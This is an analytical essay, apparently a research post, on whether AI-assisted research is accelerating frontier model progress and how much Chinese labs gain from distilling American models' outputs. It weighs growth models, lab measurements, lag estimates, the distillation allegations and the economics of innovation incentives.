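In the last column, software quality becomes infinite in less than eight years, so the model has to break down before then. A *λ* above 1 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. But growth accelerates whenever *λ* is greater than *β*, for example if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5.

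Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, put the ratio of *λ* to *β* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer model with several feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in models made research 0.5% faster, and 1% faster research made models 0.8% better, the product would be 0.4 and the effect would die out.

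A rough calculation by a group of economists suggests that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. METR, where two of the economists work, calls the parameter estimates "very loose". The least certain estimate is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models improve.

### Experiments need compute

In the equation, labour is the only input to research, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the number of agents grows much faster than the supply of chips, agents may have to wait for experiments to run.

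How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and compute count equally, and a lab gets ten times as much labour with no extra compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (labour fully replaces compute) | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
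| 0 (no replacement) | unchanged |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the speed. Automated research would then give a burst of progress that soon faded.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour could replace compute fairly easily, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, the two were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back.

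The difference depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments of a fixed size on the same chips, which eases the shortage. But if the lab has to test its ideas on models close to the size of its newest one, the experiments grow along with the models. The data cover four labs, and the results differ too much to settle this.

### One-time gains and "lossy" self-improvement

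A single number for software quality also hides the difference between easy and difficult improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples on a tree. If agents can find a share *h* of the possible improvements, then:

share left = *h* × exp(−human search − agent search) + (1 − *h*) × exp(−human search)

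If agents can reach only 40% of the improvements (*h* = 40%), people must find at least 60% themselves, however long the agents search. The agents' contribution is a one-time gain that doesn't change the rate of later progress, because people still need the same effort as before to halve whatever is left. If the next model can reach 50% of the improvements, it finds another tenth of the original total and then finds no more.

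Agent-led research in early 2026 looked much like this. Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. In a public contest to train a GPT-2-class model quickly, contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the changes credited to AI saved about 1% each, while Muon, a new training algorithm invented by people, saved 21%.

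New models have since proved results that mathematicians had sought for more than a century, so *h* is probably larger now, at least where a computer can check the answer. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, growth can sustain itself if each doubling in the length of the tasks that agents can handle leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as test loss, while a useful model has to do well on many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without harming other skills.

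Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that workers can't share limits the total speedup. If a person has to do 20% of the work, ten agents sharing the rest make the job 3.6 times as fast, a hundred make it 4.8 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than five times as fast.

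He adds that copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. In principle, a lab could get more variety by also using its rivals' models, but the earlier evidence on shared mistakes suggests this would help less than hoped. A smaller obstacle is that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

Readers of Interconnects raised several objections. One asked whether researchers could turn much of their work into easy-to-check tasks, which large numbers of agents already do well. Another expected models to produce an almost unlimited supply of useful mathematical training data, though someone replied that models are poor at inventing good data. A third asked whether the friction is permanent or temporary.

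Lambert's argument depends heavily on that last point. If the share of work that needs a person falls from 20% to 5%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from five times to 20 times. He gives good reasons to expect friction at any given time, but weaker reasons to expect it to stay the same as models improve. One reader objected that "lossy" was the wrong word because the essay is mostly about bottlenecks rather than loss, and Lambert answered that the idea needed a name to catch on.

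### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured

The 2026 measurements mostly concern AI labour. OpenAI, for example, counts the tasks its agents complete, which does not directly measure how much a new model gained from an older model's text.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks its agents. An AI classifier judges whether they succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though the company's compute had grown too.

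In November OpenAI published new figures under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at coding for inference (running finished models for users).

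Doubling the success rate on these tasks doesn't mean doubling research output. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they gave agents longer and harder tasks over the year, so the March and October tasks may not be comparable. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

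Spending on agents suggests that researchers find them useful. Denain told Lambert that the most striking figure in the September report was a monthly doubling in researchers' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He added that some of this growth might come from researchers moving work to Codex that they had previously done with ChatGPT.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

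However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). He may have meant only that AI helps build its successors, which is compatible with a steady rate of progress. The October figures deserve more weight because they measure that rate.

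Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real research. For September, an extrapolation from benchmarks implied that the best models could complete 80% of tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. In the companies' own data, that length was about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The gap is smaller when the same models are compared, but the benchmark estimates are still 33 and 41 times too long. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap this large is a reason to be cautious about evidence based on benchmarks, including the main evidence from Anthropic.

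### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most detailed outside study so far of a lab's research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

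The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed.

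METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it believes rivals could learn from its methods as well as its models' outputs.

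The data also depend partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation, because including the latest of them raises an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This finding counts somewhat against Lambert's prediction, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

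*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread with recent posts on METR's findings, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each lab has sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

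METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its finding about compute doesn't rule them out, because a lab could shift compute towards reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration across the industry coincided with reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. That acceleration appeared in three of four measures, and the fourth was based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent training hadn't focused on. A second acceleration at either lab, without a new training method to explain it, would be much better evidence that automated research compounds.

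Anthropic's code output suggests that AI labour has a real effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the average researcher's effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In the growth model above, with *λ* at 0.7, doubling research effort would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. This speedup would compound only if the resulting models raised research effort again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

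### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest acceleration is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. In November the company published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

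The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

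gw, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, thinks ordinary causes could explain the drop (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could have solved its technical problems, applied the accumulated research and used compute that had been available for some time. If so, much of the drop came from OpenAI catching up with existing discoveries, and the rate should slow again once it has used up the backlog.

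Loss also doesn't measure most of what models learn from one another in post-training. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Better pretraining text, including text that earlier models had rewritten, would lower loss, but so would better algorithms found by agents or larger training runs.

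## How much rivals gain from a leader's outputs

The fourth premise is that competition spreads improvements between labs and raises effort at the frontier. Distillation is one way improvements spread, and its importance depends on how far behind followers would be without it. Their actual lag doesn't show this, because a follower three months behind might be four months behind without the leader's outputs, or a year.

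Nearly all the public evidence concerns Chinese labs and American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer list what Chinese labs get from the United States besides model outputs: smuggled chips, purchased training environments, knowledge that spies or returning staff bring home, and the use of American models to help researchers with their work. They single out distillation, which is training on another model's outputs, because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively fixable. Any item on the list could also shorten the Chinese labs' lag, and so could their own research.

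### Backward and forward gaps

The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is the lag, or the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach today's frontier. If both sides improve steadily:

backward-looking gap = difference in score / leader's speed

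forward-looking gap = difference in score / follower's speed

Suppose a follower is 10 points behind a leader that gains 12 points a year. The leader was at the follower's current level 10 months ago, so the backward-looking gap is 10 months. If the follower gains only 8 points a year, it will need 15 months to reach the leader's current level, so the forward-looking gap is 15 months. People usually quote the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one requires a forecast.

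Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the backward-looking gap for open-weight models. For each model, he compared the day its weights became public with the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

| Model | Developer | Days behind when weights came out |
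|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lags don't shrink steadily. Llama 3.1 was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. A lag also depends on the day it is measured, since it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. K3.1 Pro was about 53 days behind when Moonshot launched it on 24 October, 64 days behind when the weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

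Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, while the similarly capable Fable 5 wasn't public until June. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, which is uncertain, Ergo was 280 days behind the best existing model rather than 175. The 175-day lag behind the best public model is still more relevant to distillation, because rivals need access to a model to learn from its outputs.

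The choice of benchmarks changes the answer even more. These are estimates of Kimi K3's lag:

| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| The same index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, used by Raschka | 3.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| The same index, fitted trends | 6.1 |

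The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. The Epoch index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the single capability score that best explains all of a model's results. K3's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, were below those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. scaling01 prefers the Epoch index as a measure of general capability and treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

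To estimate how long Chinese labs will take to match Mythos Preview, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' scores on the Epoch index. The trend reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. Moonshot's own trend is steeper and reaches that score in December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement.

Raschka's scores allow an early check of the forecasts. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days after Fable 5 launched and about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. That is faster than either forecast. But this check uses a different index, and K3 already looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's indexes.

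### Allegations and replies

The most detailed figures on distillation come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, the company attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately comment.

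| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |

These counts come from one competitor. SCSP, a Washington policy group that favours action against distillation, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that they have not been independently verified and cover different periods. Anthropic also wrote that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement of that part.

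The volumes of output are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, Moonshot would have obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1 billion. For comparison, developers have distilled R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens.

But Moonshot, which has the strongest Chinese model on Raschka's list, had only about a quarter as many exchanges as MiniMax. This is weak evidence that something other than volume decides how good a model is, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

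In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

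Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release. Anthropic launched it 37 days before K3, by scaling01's count, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) gives 12 June as the date access was restricted. Even 37 days is too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it could be enough for an extra round of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

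Several AI experts also objected that the White House had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The copyright point affects whether Moonshot did anything wrong, but not how much it gained.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns that form "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, and that DeepSeek used a dozen. We can't tell from a list of models how much each one contributed. The advisory also calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique", while accusing Chinese firms of using it maliciously (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*).

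China's government responded the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The commerce ministry's defence of distillation is compatible with Chinese labs using it heavily. Mao, like Anthropic, made a claim about results without giving figures.

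Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is an independent review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training text in languages other than Chinese. A 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan describes using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of agents.

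The documents show that distillation is routine in Chinese research and industry. Government policy encourages it as a way to get cheap models into factories, but doesn't tell companies to use American models as teachers. The projects that Reuters describes mostly gave a smaller model one skill, so they reveal little about how Moonshot or DeepSeek train their largest models, which the lag figures are based on. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

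### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI used public results for its April 2026 guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

Epoch first considers copying the leader's methods without using its outputs. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models. Epoch therefore doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

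It then looks at how much pretraining compute models trained on R1's outputs saved compared with ordinary models that reached the same scores. The saving was severalfold on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. Such different results suggest that a single benchmark can't give a general figure.

Two broader comparisons suggest that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's effect. OpenAI's mini models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Neither token counts nor parameter counts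 convert exactly into compute.

Epoch adds four caveats:

1. A student can be too small to hold what its teacher knows. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundredth of its teacher's size kept the same broad set of skills.
2. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.
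3. Leaders can keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.
4. A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so the follower still has to build training environments and pay for its own attempts.

Epoch's estimate concerns compute, while the dispute is mostly about time. To convert one into the other, suppose that effective compute at the frontier (the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them) grows tenfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is then 12 months behind, and a saving shortens the lag as follows:

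months gained = 12 × log(compute saving) / log(yearly growth)

| Compute saved by distillation | Months gained | Remaining lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 3 times | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 9.3 | 2.7 |

The growth rate here is an assumption, and faster growth would shrink the gain. At thirtyfold a year, a threefold saving is worth 3.9 months. The calculation also applies the saving to all of the follower's work, though distillation mainly helps with post-training. With those reservations, Epoch's estimate implies that leaders' outputs save a follower with little compute some months, which is a large part of the lags that Raschka and scaling01 measured.

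### The case that distillation matters less now

Lambert thinks the gain is smaller and falling. He places most distillation in supervised fine-tuning and in mid-training, a stage just before post-training, where a teacher model's worked answers give the new model an initial way of reasoning. Distillation is most useful when a lab enters a new field. For example, American labs are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark. A Chinese lab could collect some problems, get answers from a frontier model and fine-tune on them, but it would still have to generate and filter much more data and run extensive reinforcement learning before its model came near K3.

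Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar but stronger argument. He thinks the large gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and that losing access to American models would not greatly harm this stage of training. He cites R1-Zero as a precedent because it had no examples of reasoning to learn from. If a model rarely succeeds, a lab can also start by fine-tuning it on the model's own correct attempts, as in STaR, although this uses more compute.

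Millidge adds that American labs get their own examples by paying experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to write out solutions, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. He calls this distilling from humans. He says Chinese labs distil from models instead because it is much cheaper and almost as good, but that China has plenty of experts who could write solutions too. Millidge has a stake in the argument, since his company, Zyphra, also distils from other companies' models.

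He and Lambert give good reasons to think that reinforcement learning produces most of the final score, but leaving out the early examples could still lower that score a lot. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 0.1% of its attempts, and fine-tuning on a few thousand worked answers raises that to 10%. With 16 attempts per problem, the model would solve 81% of the problems at least once after fine-tuning, but only 1.6% without it. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so without the examples, most of the later improvement might have been much delayed or might not have happened, even though all of it came from the model's own attempts.

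R1-Zero shows that a very large model can do without such examples in mathematics and programming, where its base model already succeeded sometimes. Early attempts at newer skills, such as long tasks that use many tools, may succeed much less often. According to Anthropic, the accused labs mostly asked Claude about these newer skills.

A leader's model can also help with reinforcement learning. Millidge says the real bottlenecks are varied training environments and reliable verifiers. According to Anthropic, some of the traffic was meant to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Lambert replies that DeepSeek had very few exchanges, probably for an experiment or the first version of an internal model. He also considers the strongest models too expensive, and graders too unreliable, for this to help much. His point about volume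 is convincing for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, but less so for MiniMax's 13 million.

Lambert also argues that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo, who publish their full training recipes, had great difficulty updating them to use the strongest models, and a smaller model often worked better. This fits the earlier result that DeepSeek-V3.2 produced better command-line agents than Claude Opus 4.6 did. If open-weight models teach as well as closed ones, followers would lose little if a leader cut them off. They might even gain, because an open model also provides its full output probabilities.

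MiniMax's behaviour suggests that at least one lab sees value in learning from a newer teacher model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax had more at stake than most commentators, but it may have been wrong about the newer model's value, or may only have been testing it.

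### How both sides could be right

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The two accounts may not conflict, because the official was explaining why the gap narrowed, while the other two may have been explaining why Chinese models are good.

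Suppose the leader gains 12 points in a year and the follower gains 14, including 3 it would not have gained without distillation. Distillation then accounts for about a fifth of the follower's progress. It also accounts for all of the narrowing of the gap, because without it the follower would have gained 11 points and fallen further behind. In this example, Lambert, Millidge and the official would all be right.

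In his April White House memo, Kratsios wrote that foreign actors can't replicate the full capabilities of American models by copying their outputs, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The American lead over China grew between January and November 2025, while distillation campaigns were reportedly under way, which doesn't fit a simple account in which distillation closes the gap. SCSP's approximate readings from a chart of the Epoch index show the lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The US advisory traces the campaigns back to "at least late 2024". They may still have kept the lead from growing more, and earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't separate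 China's own progress from what it gained by distilling.

Several other things could produce convergence. scaling01 observed that on the Intelligence Index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, and suggests that:

- catching up is easier than leading, because the frontier shows which directions work;
- the index covers well-known skills that labs can train for directly;
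- a comparison of the fastest-growing Chinese labs picks out those whose risks paid off;
- American labs are holding back their best models.

scaling01 suspects that all of these contribute, together with distillation. Raschka's lags contain a similar puzzle. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, but its model was 175 days behind and Moonshot's only 64. Distillation could explain the difference, and so could better research at Moonshot or a later start at Amazon.

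### What could settle it

Some commentators treat the autumn of 2026 as a natural experiment, because Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation and no Chinese lab released a major flagship for more than two months. Some took the gap as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) presents that model as the clearest counterexample to this view, and cites Moonshot's statement that K3's improvement came mainly from original architecture, including a new form of attention and a new way of dividing the model into specialised parts.

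Neither inference is sound. Two months is a normal interval between flagship models. K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), so it kept whatever K3 had learned from American models. Moonshot also hadn't lost access to all American models. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. An outsider surely can't copy an architecture from a model's answers, as Moonshot says, but a better architecture makes training more efficient, and the lab still needs material to train on.

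scaling01 proposes comparing subjects instead of dates. American labs block many answers about hacking, biology and chemistry for safety reasons, so rivals can learn less from their models in those fields. If distillation matters a lot, Chinese models should lag further behind there than in ordinary programming. One early result fits. On simulated network attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, although it came close to the newer Opus 4.8 on many programming benchmarks. But these simulations are also much longer and harder to prepare for than the programming benchmarks, so the result may only show that GLM-5.2 had trained for well-known tests.

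Tracking the same subjects over time would remove some of that ambiguity. Suppose a follower is 4 months behind in both programming and hacking when the leader begins to block answers about hacking. A year later, the follower is 5 months behind in programming and 9 in hacking. The 1-month increase in programming indicates how much the hacking lag would have grown anyway, so the block accounts for the other 4 months of the increase in hacking. This works only if the follower put the same effort into both subjects throughout.

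The most direct test would be for a follower to post-train two copies of one base model on the same budget. One copy would learn from the leader's outputs, while the other could learn from human experts, open-weight teachers or more of its own attempts. Both copies would then need the full course of reinforcement learning, because an early advantage may grow or disappear during that stage. The comparison should use private tests that the follower had not seen. If the copy trained without the leader's outputs caught up after two more months of training, those outputs would have saved two months. If it never caught up on long agent tasks, Millidge would be wrong about those tasks, even if he was right about mathematics.

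## Whether copying makes leading labs invest more or less

Copying can help a follower catch up without advancing the frontier, but it may also change how much the leader invests in its next model. Economic theory gives reasons to expect both less investment and more. Which effect is larger depends on how much a leader earns by being ahead and how much it would lose if it stopped improving.

### Rewards for inventing and reasons to escape

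Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* why copying discourages invention. Information costs far less to reproduce than to discover, so a single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by copying it. Because inventors capture only part of the value they create (the appropriability problem), they invest too little. A lab that sells access to its model has an unusual version of this problem, because rivals could train on any answer it sells.

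Legal protection solves only part of the problem because, as Arrow noted, using information productively reveals some of it. Epoch AI describes a similar effect in AI research and compares it to the first four-minute mile. Once one lab makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and work to reproduce it, which they would do even if distillation were blocked.

Arrow also showed that a secure monopoly has less reason to invent. Suppose a leader earns $20 million a month from its current model and would earn $30 million from a better one. Inventing the better model would add only $10 million a month to its earnings, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain all $30 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the leader would mostly be replacing its own profits.

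*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines these incentives in one model. When two equally advanced companies compete hard, neither earns much, so both invest to pull ahead and escape the competition. A company that is behind already earns little, and tougher competition mainly reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it invests less.

The effect of more competition therefore depends on how many industries have evenly matched companies. When competition is weak, matched companies have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay evenly matched and extra competition leads companies to innovate more. When competition is strong, one company soon pulls ahead, so most industries have a leader and a laggard, and extra competition discourages the laggards from innovating. As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls.

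### When a shorter lead still pays

Suppose a new model costs the leader $200 million to develop and earns $30 million a month while it is ahead. A 10-month lead brings in $300 million, for a profit of $100 million. If copying shortens the lead to 4 months, the model brings in only $120 million, for a loss of $80 million. The leader needs a lead of almost 7 months to break even.

This calculation leaves out the income the leader may lose from its older products if it doesn't build a new model and a rival overtakes it. The table, in millions of dollars, adds the existing income that a new model would protect.

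| Lead | Existing income at risk | Result of building | Result of standing still | Advantage of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| 4 months | 0 | −80 | 0 | −80 |
| 4 months | 120 | −80 | −120 | +40 |
| 4 months | 240 | −80 | −240 | +160 |

With $120 million at risk, the leader builds a model that loses money, because not building would lose more. But copying has reduced its incentive to build from $100 million to $40 million. Only if more than $180 million is at risk, the amount copying takes from the new model's income, does a close follower give the leader a stronger incentive to build than it had with a 10-month lead. Labs with large existing businesses are therefore the most likely to respond by investing. Copying still leaves them poorer, though, so they may have less money for later models.

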